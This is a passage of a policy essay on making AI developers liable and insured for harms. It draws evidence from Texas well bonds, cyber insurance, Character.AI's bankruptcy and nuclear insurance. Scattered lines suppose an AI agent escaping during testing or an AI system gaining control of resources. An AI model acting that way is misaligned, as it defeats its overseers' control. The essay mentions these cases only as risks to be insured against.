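| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the industry. Many small producers sold their wells. Among the smallest 60%, 15.6% of leases changed hands that year, compared with 9% in the years before and after. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better records, and the smaller producers that stayed cut their output by about 5%.

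Environmental outcomes improved. Departing producers left 65% fewer orphan wells per lease they had operated, and violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

The blowout figure is the least certain. Blowouts are rare, and Boomhower could only count them for the state as a whole. When he used Louisiana for comparison, the estimated fall was 51%, with a margin of error from roughly 5% to 97%. He also measured blowouts and violations from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any producer had to comply. Drillers may have prepared early, as Weil hopes AI developers would if legislators announced new liability rules in advance. Measuring from that date also leaves more room for other explanations, though the other Texas rule changes at the time were mostly procedural.

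The bonds worked even though they were often too small. *Managing Environmental Liability* finds that bonds fell short of the average cost of plugging orphan wells in 11 of the 13 states it examines. In Texas they covered only a sixth of clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Until September 2004, some producers there could pay the state a fee of 12.5% of the bond's value instead of posting a bond, according to a Texas Legislature bill analysis.

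A small bond may have been enough because plugging a well is cheap and the method is well known. The state spent about $14,300 on each orphan well, far less than the harm Boomhower estimates. AI developers have no equally reliable way to make a dangerous system safe, so requiring a bond from them might improve safety less and drive out more companies. Some of the drillers that left may also have been safe, because checking even a tiny company costs an insurer money, which can push the price of a bond above the harm the insurer expects.

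### Moving the danger to smaller companies

Texas made it harder for companies that couldn't pay for accidents to do dangerous work. Where no such rule exists, a rich company can avoid liability by leaving the dangerous work to a poor one. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studies this problem for substances that make workers ill many years after exposure. By the time the workers sue, a small employer may have spent its profits and closed. A large company might therefore buy a hazardous component from a small supplier instead of making it.

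Ringleb and Wiggins statistically analyzed small firms that entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980. In a book chapter on the same subject, they link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky sectors. They suggest that large companies' attempts to avoid liability may be a significant problem.

This is weaker evidence than the pollution study. The change in liability was part of a long national trend, so no comparable group of hazardous businesses was unaffected. Congress also introduced workplace safety rules in 1970, which could have affected large and small firms differently. And counting new companies doesn't show whether more workers fell ill.

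*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a recent paper by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, gives more direct evidence from American oil and gas wells. It finds that wells often change owners, especially wells that earn little, and that these tend to go to companies with lower revenue. The transferred wells produce about as much as similar wells that stayed with their owners, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

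Training costs too much for a frontier developer to easily hand it over to a tiny company, but the developer could leave the riskiest uses of its models to one. A start-up with $1 million could run AI agents with access to thousands of strangers' bank accounts, and victims might have to prove that the frontier developer was at fault to recover much money.

### Companies that can pay

The largest Texas drillers did not commit noticeably fewer violations after 2001, and subsidiaries with good credit did not start polluting more after *Bestfoods*. Both results fit the theory, since neither change made much difference to what those companies expected to pay. But they don't show that liability had been keeping the companies careful, because the companies might have been careful due to inspectors, their reputation or their engineers' own standards.

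Some other research does suggest that liability restrains companies. Akey and Appel cite two studies from 2002. Alberini and Austin linked strict liability to fewer environmental accidents, and Stafford linked it to better compliance with regulations. These links are harder to interpret than the effects of a sudden court ruling, because places that choose strict liability may also take pollution more seriously in other ways.

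Liability did not deter DuPont from causing pollution that eventually cost it around $1 billion, which it could afford. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales use internal documents that came out in trials to work out why the company went ahead. They rule out ignorance, bad luck and bad governance as explanations. Given a reasonable estimate of the chance of getting caught, polluting was the profitable choice, even if preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

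Shapira and Zingales picked a company already known to have polluted, so the case can't show how often liability fails to deter rich companies. It does show that being able to pay isn't enough for liability to deter a company. The company also has to expect that someone will find out what it did, and an AI developer that keeps the only records of what its agents did could reasonably doubt that.

### Hidden causes and shared failures in cybersecurity

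Computer break-ins are more like the harms people fear from AI agents than pollution is. Polluted soil stays in place and investigators can test it, but victims of a break-in may never learn the cause, and one flaw in popular software can expose thousands of companies at once. A company that loses its customers' data may face lawsuits, and many companies buy insurance against these and other costs of an attack. In theory, insurers charge careless companies more, which gives those companies a reason to improve their security.

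Cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' overall risk, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). The first reason the paper gives is poor data. American companies generally had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Past attacks were also a poor guide to future ones because criminals changed their methods. Insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware (attacks that lock files until the victim pays) in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

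Insurers also struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. They mostly relied on long questionnaires, which often didn't show whether a company had set up its defences properly. They also worried that stricter checks would send customers to competitors. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spent $1 million on better security might pay the same premium as before.

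Cyber insurers also learned little from their own claims. They often brought in lawyers to manage the investigation after an attack, and some lawyers didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because the victims might use it in court. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped their customers limit their liability without making attacks much less likely. They expect the same result for many kinds of AI risk, though not for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and common enough for insurers to count.

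Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more positive, crediting nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, so that a thief can no longer get into an account with just a stolen password. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. Insurers could have spread this one useful precaution while doing little to spread others.

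The cybersecurity record has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without liability or insurance. It is also an imperfect test of developer liability, because software makers usually use their licences to disclaim responsibility for security flaws. The company that gets hacked therefore often pays for a mistake that only the software maker could have fixed. Strict liability for AI developers would correct that, but insurers would still lack data, and one flaw in a popular model could still cause thousands of claims at once.

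Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to act early to require companies to report AI incidents. Congress waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers and regulators would know much more now if Congress had acted twenty years earlier.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company Megan Garcia sued, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. Earlier that year it had settled Garcia's lawsuit and others over suicide and self-harm by teenagers, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). It still faced other private suits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators.

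Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company owned by a New York investment fund, won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models at auction with a bid of just over $32 million. Character.AI announced the result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims held by Character.AI. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

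These prices give only a rough idea of what injured people might recover. In its court filings, the company put both its debts and its assets at between $50 million and $100 million, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the winning bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If Disney also pays in cash, the sales will raise $44.7 million, which would cover 89% of $50 million in debts or 45% of $100 million.

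Claimants could get much less than that, because bankruptcy lawyers and some other creditors get paid first. They could also get more if the company has other money or the court values their claims below the company's estimate. Pending lawsuits make the total debt especially hard to estimate.

Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a licence to Character.AI's technology. Two years later Character.AI reported no more than $100 million in assets, so little of that money can have remained for people with claims against the company. The buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the business free of most old claims. The chatbots can therefore keep running under a new owner while injured people compete with other creditors for the proceeds.

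One bankruptcy can't show what caused it or whether liability deterred anyone. 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026) lists copyright disputes among the company's troubles, along with the lawsuits and safety investigations, and the company may also have had ordinary business problems. To judge deterrence, researchers would need to know what Character.AI and its competitors would have released if they had never expected to be sued. Other developers might take the bankruptcy as a warning, or they might notice that the company's founders had sold a very valuable licence before it failed.

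### Disasters too rare to measure

An AI developer may resemble a large Texas driller or a small one, depending on the size of the accident. A developer with $10 billion can easily pay for a $10 million injury, but it can pay for only 1 percent of the harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe. Even a tiny oil producer with $20,000 could pay for about 17 percent of the harm from an orphan well.

The industrial studies support the idea that companies take less care when someone else will pay for the harm they cause. The Texas study also suggests that governments can correct some of this carelessness by making companies show in advance that someone will pay. But none of these studies covers a harm nearly as large as the catastrophes people fear from AI, or one that stopped the courts from working. Applying their results to such a harm means relying on the theory far beyond where anyone has tested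 it.

Economists could measure the effects in Texas because the harms were common. Departing producers had been leaving about 16 orphan wells a month, and the number fell to about three. Suppose instead that five AI developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. There is a 37% chance that none will happen in twenty years. If liability halved the risk, that chance would rise to 61%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that liability was working, and people who doubted the danger could reasonably say there had never been much to prevent.

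## Whether insurers can price the risk

Rare disasters are hard to study and insure, yet most plans for AI liability depend on insurance. Hanson and Weil would both make insurance compulsory.

Proponents of insurance argue that it adds money, so a developer with $10 billion and a $20 billion policy can pay for a $30 billion accident. The insurer also makes its own estimate of the danger, and loses money if that estimate is too low. Insurance also makes the developer pay sooner, because a lawsuit over a new model might take six years, but the premium is due before the release. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that this matters most for developers that underestimate the risk.

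In the earlier example of the winner's curse, the most optimistic developer released its system because it expected to earn $300 million and pay only $100 million in damages. If it had to buy $10 billion of cover from an insurer that knew the true chance of harm was 5%, the premium would be at least $500 million, or $250 million if the developer also paid for the $100 million safety programme. Either way the release would lose money, even if the managers still thought the insurer was wrong.

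But insurance can also make a developer less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the premium were $500 million with or without the safety programme, an insured developer would have no financial reason to buy the programme. Insurers limit moral hazard by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those who skip basic precautions. According to Trout's 2025 paper, Weil would prefer policies that pay only after the developer's own assets have run out.

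Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance also depends on liability. An insurer pays only what its customer owes. If negligence law excuses a developer because no known precaution would have helped, the insurer owes nothing either, and the premium won't reflect the danger. Texas drillers already had a clear duty to plug their wells when the state made them post bonds, whereas AI developers' duties to strangers are much less clear.

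### Weil's version

In the plan Weil described on AXRP, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and require the developer to have enough insurance to cover it. The developer would have to wait to deploy the system until it found an insurer willing to sell the policy at a price it could afford, or until its investors provided enough capital for it to insure itself.

His post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* extends the insurance requirement to training. The coverage required for training would depend on the dangerous abilities the developer expected the model to have, and the coverage required for deployment would depend on those found in testing. This would help with accidents before release, such as an agent escaping during a test.

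Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the latest version of his proposal, suggests annual policies that cover the whole developer instead of one model. The insurer would have to reassess the risk after a big change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights.

Weil offers insurance as an alternative to private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire auditors licensed by the government. Weil worries that developers would choose lenient ones, much as banks shopped around for generous credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay for the resulting accidents.

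### How much cover insurers would sell

Weil told AXRP that, as he roughly understood it, insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. In his first paper, he had assumed that insurers could cover as much as $1 trillion. Trout's 2025 paper puts the limit at no more than $20 billion. His figure is higher than Weil's partly because he adds up the several policies that some companies hold. He finds that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions.

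That assumption looks far too high. American property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion of capital above their obligations in 2023, and Trout estimates that it supported $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover. A single $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of that capital. Weil's 2026 article cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about 15 times the insurers' spare capital.

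The $20 billion limit applies to risks that insurers understand. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

The table shows how much difference insurance would make to a developer with $10 billion whose system could do $1 trillion of harm. The $100 million safety programme would halve the chance of that harm. The last column assumes the insurer cuts the premium by the full amount the programme saves it.

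| Insurance | Money available for victims | Share of the harm | Risk above which the programme is worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | 1% | 2% |
| $500 million | $10.5 billion | 1.05% | 1.9% |
| $20 billion | $30 billion | 3% | 0.67% |
| Enough for the whole harm | $1 trillion | 100% | 0.02% |

The cover that insurers might sell today would hardly change the developer's decision. Cover of $20 billion would help much more, but the developer would still ignore most of the harm.

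Trout concludes that the extra money matters less than how insurers might change developers' behavior. He hopes insurers would correct overconfidence, discourage reckless racing, and pay for safety research that each developer would otherwise leave to its competitors. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets in mid-2025 and could have paid $20 billion themselves, though many start-ups could not. He also guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

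Developers could also raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which reinsurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors earn high interest on the money they put into a fund, but lose some or all of that money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, and that the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. But an AI disaster would probably also crash AI companies' shares, so investors who held both would lose money on both at once. It is also hard to decide what should trigger a payout. Waiting for a court judgment would be slow, while an automatic trigger, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, might not match the harm.

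### Pricing without a record of losses

Car insurers can set prices using records of millions of crashes, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Insurers often enter a new market by selling small policies and waiting to see what claims come in. According to the Institute for Law & AI, most early cyber policies covered only data breaches, because companies had to report those. Trout points out that insurers can't take this approach if the first claim could ruin them, so they tend to leave the market.

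Before the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

Weil replies that insurers don't need to know the exact chance of a catastrophe, only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage. They insured satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses. He expects them to charge more where the evidence is limited.

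That may be enough to keep insurers in business, but it weakens the argument that liability costs little when the danger is small. Suppose a system has a 0.01% chance each year of doing $2 billion of harm, so the developer's expected liability is $200,000 a year. At a 6% premium, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million a year, or 600 times as much, because the insurer can't tell that the system is so safe. A sceptic who accepted liability because it would cost almost nothing for harmless systems could reasonably object.

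Weil thinks of the extra charge as a tax on systems that are hard to evaluate. Developers could reduce it by letting insurers test their models and inspect their safeguards. This should work for some dangers, such as weak security against theft. But if the best available tests can't show whether a very capable system is safe, its developer will pay the extra charge no matter how much access it gives insurers.

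Trout is fairly optimistic that insurers can price AI risk. He argues that they do reasonably well with dangers they have noticed, even when they have little data, but badly with ones they haven't. Life insurers coped fairly well with COVID-19 because they had planned for pandemics, while many property insurers were surprised by claims from businesses that had to close. Insurers are already aware of the risk of AI catastrophes, but they have no equivalent of the past epidemics that life insurers could study.

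Trout also argues that even crude pricing can help. A premium based only on the size of a developer's business gives the developer a reason to do less of the risky activity, though no extra reason to do it carefully. A tax based on computing power would have much the same effect.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection applies more strongly to a developer's customers, who may pay for the insurance through higher prices, than to strangers who never buy the product.

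### Shopping for the most optimistic insurer

The insurer that stopped the optimistic developer knew the true risk. Suppose instead that five insurers put the chance of the $10 billion harm at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, and each charges only the damages it expects to pay. The developer will take the lowest quote, $100 million, and release its system after all.

The other four developers will do the same. The developer that correctly estimated the risk at 5% held its system back when it had to pay the damages itself. With a $100 million policy, it can earn $300 million and leave the damages to the insurer. Competition between insurers could therefore spread the most optimistic estimate to the whole industry, and the winner's curse would do more harm than without insurance.

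An insurer that charges too little to cover common accidents, such as car crashes, soon loses money and raises its prices. But one that charges too little to cover a one-in-a-thousand-year catastrophe might collect premiums for decades before anyone could prove the price was too low. Insurers know about the winner's curse, and Trout suggests that they add a charge for uncertainty partly to avoid it.

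An insurer can also be judgment-proof. Weil accepts that premiums probably won't reflect extreme catastrophes, because an insurer that can't pay for one has no more at stake than a paid auditor. His main criticism of auditors therefore applies to insurers too, for the harms that worried advocates fear most. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of extreme risks. He also expects precautions against smaller losses, such as better containment and monitoring, to prevent some catastrophes.

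Trout's solution is to stop developers from shopping around. He would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. They would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and insurers couldn't apply their usual exclusions for biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers would have to use a financially strong insurer, and it couldn't be a captive, an insurer that covers only its parent company.

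Because ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell such a policy, Trout wants the government to encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government would force existing insurers to form a joint association. He prefers the mutual because its members would pay for each other's accidents and share the savings from preventing them, which would give careful developers a reason to watch reckless ones. But if the whole industry is too optimistic, an insurer it owns may be too. An association of outside insurers seems safer in that respect, although Trout expects it to charge more and invest less in prevention.

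A single insurer also works better under strict liability than under negligence. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company's precautions with the standards of its industry. Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry could reduce its claims by keeping those standards low, and might avoid paying for research that would raise them.

If there were only one insurer, it would have much the same power as a licensing office, because a developer that couldn't satisfy it couldn't buy coverage elsewhere. Weil thinks that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the liability system is working. Trout is more worried about refusals, and says that halting AI development because nobody would sell insurance would be a pyrrhic victory. The disagreement matters because insurers may refuse a policy simply because they don't understand the risk, and a refusal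 for that reason isn't evidence of whether the AI is dangerous.

### Who decides how much cover to require

Weil's 2024 plan required a regulator to judge the worst case, but in his 2026 article he says the government could set minimum insurance cover without judging which models are safe. That is true if every developer must carry the same amount, but if more dangerous systems require more cover, the government has to decide which systems are more dangerous.

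A limit on how much coverage insurers will sell makes it easier to decide how much to require. If the limit were $20 billion, an official who thinks the worst case is $50 billion and one who thinks it is $5 trillion could both require that amount. But an official who thinks the worst case is $100 million would want much less. At an annual premium of 6% of coverage, a $100 million policy costs $6 million a year and a $20 billion policy costs $1.2 billion. Officials who disagree about the size of the risk would therefore also disagree about how much developers should pay every year, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

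### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have been pulling back from covering AI risks. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could include claims over a product that merely contains AI. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, according to a report in The Information cited by CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

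These exclusions affect the many businesses that use AI as well as the few that develop it. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, argues that many American businesses effectively can't do anything they can't insure. If so, insurers are already restricting AI, but without distinguishing careful uses from careless ones.

Some insurers now sell policies made for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors. Some cyber policies now cover fraud that uses faked voices or video and security failures caused by AI. Weil sees these as a foundation for larger policies, but they cover fairly ordinary losses. Trout found in 2025 that older, general policies would probably also cover most small AI accidents, unless insurers added exclusions. Nearly all of those policies already excluded warlike acts, nuclear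 harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so the worst AI catastrophes were largely uninsured.

Leading developers publish little about their own insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. At $10 million per death, $300 million would cover 30 deaths. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims. Trout expects the largest technology companies to meet any insurance requirement through captives, which are insurers they own themselves, if the law allows it. This would add neither outside money nor an independent opinion of the risk.

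### What nuclear power did

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Electricity companies didn't want to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers didn't want to cover a kind of accident they had never seen. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made operators carry insurance, limited their total liability, and promised government money for some losses above the insurance. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to share the risk.

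Since January 2024 the operator of each large nuclear site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the cap on liability. Congress would decide whether to give victims more than that. No accident has yet required the operators' contributions.

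The insurers seem to have priced the risk well. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. By 1992, the accident record showed that the insurers had been closer. Their premiums may have included a margin for uncertainty, so perhaps they were more cautious than well informed, but caution is part of what Weil wants from an insurer.

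The pool also employs nuclear engineers to inspect reactors, and it charges higher premiums for those that do badly. Trout finds that the pool's ratings match those of official inspectors fairly well. But the reactors must also meet strict federal safety rules, so it is hard to know how much insurance has contributed to the industry's safety record. Trout also notes that, even after almost seventy years of experience, the pool offers little or no more cover than it did in 1957, adjusted for inflation. AI insurers may also be slow to raise their limits.

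Some researchers would copy the second layer. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. Five developers with $10 billion each could then pay $50 billion between them, and each would have a reason to watch the others. Weil's 2026 article also suggests joint liability for harms too large to insure. But reactor operators can inspect each other fairly freely because they rarely compete for customers, while AI developers might not want their rivals' engineers inside their laboratories.

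### Trout's cap and Weil's objection

In his 2024 paper on catastrophic losses, Trout proposes a similar law for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Liability would be strict. It would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, not the companies that supplied or used the system. Insurers would not have to cover several companies for the same accident, so they could offer the developer more cover.

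The law would also cap what the developer could owe. Trout argues that bankruptcy already caps it, so a legal cap well above the developer's own wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. He thinks that without a cap, premiums would be too high for anyone to pay. He suggests that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

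Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents, as a model for AI. A cap makes sense if the aim is to make sure victims receive some money, but he wants liability to prevent catastrophes. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so they can require the precautions that capped liability no longer encourages. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of extreme harm.

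The strength of his objection depends on the size of the cap and the developer's wealth. If a developer has $10 billion in assets and a $20 billion insurance policy, victims can't collect more than $30 billion, so a $200 billion cap changes nothing. But suppose a company with $500 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. With no cap, halving that chance would save it $2.5 billion in expected damages. With a $200 billion cap, it would save $1 billion. With a $16 billion cap, like the nuclear one, it would save only $80 million, so the company wouldn't pay for the $100 million safety programme.

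Even the $200 billion cap could make the company less careful if safety were expensive. If halving the risk required a release delay that cost $1.5 billion, the company would accept the delay without the cap but not with it. Trout's claim that a higher cap wouldn't make developers more careful seems right for cheap precautions, but long delays may be among the most useful precautions for AI.

The cap could also interfere with Weil's plan for near misses, since Trout would apply the cap to events that could easily have been catastrophes. An award for a small chance of human extinction could be far larger than $200 billion.

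Under the proposal in Trout's companion paper, developers would still pay for the risk above the cap. They would pay in advance through the training-run fee described earlier, and the government would act as insurer of last resort. The government would use some of the fee revenue to match what developers spent on safety research, with larger matching payments for projects that many developers supported.

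Weil has since become somewhat more open to a government role. In a 2026 article, he says public money could help cover harms too large for private insurers, as it does for terrorism in the United States, where a federal law limits total payments to $100 billion a year. But public money alone pays victims without making developers more careful. To make them more careful, the government has to charge developers a price that falls when they reduce the risk.

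Under the nuclear programme, the government charged each reactor a fee based on its maximum power output, so an operator couldn't lower the fee by running the reactor more safely. Trout criticises that formula but recommends basing his own fee on the effective computing power used in training. In his sample survey question, respondents estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. Unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions, the fee would have the same flaw as a tax on computing power.

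## Whether sceptics and worried advocates accept liability

People who fear advanced AI and people who doubt the danger have both supported liability, but most endorsed the principle that developers should pay for the harm they cause. The two camps agree much less about the details that a working rule also has to settle: whether careful developers pay, how much insurance developers must carry, what they owe for near misses, and whether lawsuits replace safety rules or add to them.

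### Worried people who support it

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and he wants an international halt to its development. He and Hanson have disagreed about foom (rapid AI self-improvement) since 2008, so Yudkowsky's reaction is a fairly tough test of Hanson's compromise. In a note added to his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson quotes Yudkowsky as saying he "could see it actually helping" if governments enforced the compromise worldwide.

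That answer is favourable, but it depends on a treaty that no legislature can bring about alone. If countries could agree on such a treaty, they might also be able to agree on the halt Yudkowsky would prefer. The answer also doesn't specify how large M and F, the two numbers in Hanson's formula, should be.

The blogger Peter McCluskey at first thought Hanson's plan was nearly a total ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. After more thought, he supported it as a modest improvement on any pause or ban that governments were likely to adopt. He wants the most ambitious developers in every country to carry insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He argues that whoever has to pay for an accident has better reasons to study the risk than politicians or industry committees.

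He supports the policy, but his forecasts are gloomy. If countries agreed on it, he put a 55% chance on a leaky ban, in which some companies would postpone risky training while others found ways around the insurance requirement. He put a 20% chance on companies carrying on at full speed, and only 10% on the outcome he hoped for, a delay of a year or two with more safety research. Overall, he guessed that the policy had a 5% chance of producing an important safety benefit, which he called a great deal because he thought the situation was precarious.

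A 5% chance of an important benefit matters a great deal only if the danger is very large. A sceptic who accepted all of McCluskey's forecasts would conclude that the policy would probably delay useful technology and almost certainly achieve nothing. McCluskey's support therefore depends on his estimate of the risk, and Hanson's plan was supposed to make such an estimate unnecessary.

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that liability could be a useful tool but wouldn't solve "the incentives for racing for superintelligence", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He also expected liability rules written for particular industries to suit general-purpose systems badly, because the same model can help discover a drug, find flaws in software and design a dangerous compound.

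Liability can't easily stop a race between developers. Suppose a developer with $10 billion has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would bankrupt it, and a six-month delay would halve that chance. The delay would save it $100 million in expected damages. But if waiting also carried a 10% chance of losing a $10 billion market to a competitor, the delay would have an expected cost of $1 billion. The competitor faces the same liability and can make the same calculation, so both release early.

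Some people in AI safety circles think campaigning for strict liability is a mistake. Legislators usually keep strict liability for activities that everyone can see are dangerous, so those who doubt that AI is one of them have little reason to vote for it. On this view, disagreement about the risk makes strict liability harder to pass, whereas Weil sees that disagreement as the main reason to choose it.

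### Sceptics of the danger and sceptics of the courts

Hanson is less worried about AI and still wants strict liability, but he designed the policy himself, so his support is weak evidence that other sceptics will accept it. *An Old-School Solution to the New Problems of AI* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, describes the traditional tort system as well equipped to handle those problems. That system relies mainly on negligence, so someone could agree with the article and still reject nearly everything that Hanson and Weil would add.

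Kevin Frazier objects even to relying on the existing system. According to Weil, Frazier wants Congress to stop states from setting their own AI liability rules. He expects dozens of different state laws to hold back innovation and hurt small developers most. He also doubts that judges and state governments have the technical expertise to apply such laws consistently.

Frazier's objection applies even to harmless systems with low expected liability, because their makers would still have to understand fifty states' rules and argue before judges who might get things wrong. Weil replies that the basic rules of negligence are much the same in every state. He adds that strict liability sets no required precautions, so a developer's incentive is the same everywhere.

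Weil is right about precautions, but states could still differ on which injuries count, how much juries may award and which defences are available. He accepts there is an argument for a single federal liability law. If Congress passed one, Frazier's worry about conflicting state rules would be much weaker, though his doubts about judges would remain.

Dean Ball takes the danger seriously, and thinks free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of new capabilities. He is sceptical of regulators and of lawsuits, which he thinks have served other industries badly. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government license several private oversight bodies. A developer could choose to join one and meet a higher standard of care. In return, people harmed by its customers' misuse of its models could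 not bring tort claims against it.

The trade attracts only developers who fear being sued. If joining cost $20 million a year, a developer that expected to pay $5 million a year in misuse claims would stay out, and one that expected to pay $50 million would join. Stronger liability would therefore bring more developers into Ball's scheme, so his proposal is more compatible with Weil's than it first looks. But someone would have to decide in advance which precautions were good enough, and a developer that joined would owe nothing even if a customer used its model to cause a catastrophe. The protection covers only misuse, so victims of an AI agent acting on its own could presumably still sue.

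Most of the disagreement may be over the numbers that Hanson left open. Suppose a sceptic thinks a system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm. Ordinary strict liability would cost its developer an expected $10,000 a year, which the sceptic can easily accept. But even the smallest amount of insurance McCluskey suggests would cost $600 million a year at a 6% premium, if anyone would sell it.

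### Ramakrishnan's change of view

Ramakrishnan has supported liability both as a substitute for regulation and as an addition to it. In May 2024, he joined van der Merwe and other colleagues in giving tort law an important but limited role. Weil described that role as subsidiary, mostly a "gap-filler" until governments put proper regulation in place, and argued that it should be larger.

Four months later Ramakrishnan seemed to have moved most of the way to Weil's position. In a Wall Street Journal article of 24 September 2024, headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he wrote that detailed rules might be premature because understanding of AI safety was still at an early stage and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He argued that lawmakers should build on tort law instead.

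By July 2025 he was working on regulation with Ball. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. They thought one of the main tasks of such laws, at least for now, was to help policymakers and the public understand the risks, so that people would disagree about them less. The requirements might range from developers disclosing their riskiest activities to the government supervising them as closely as it does nuclear plants.

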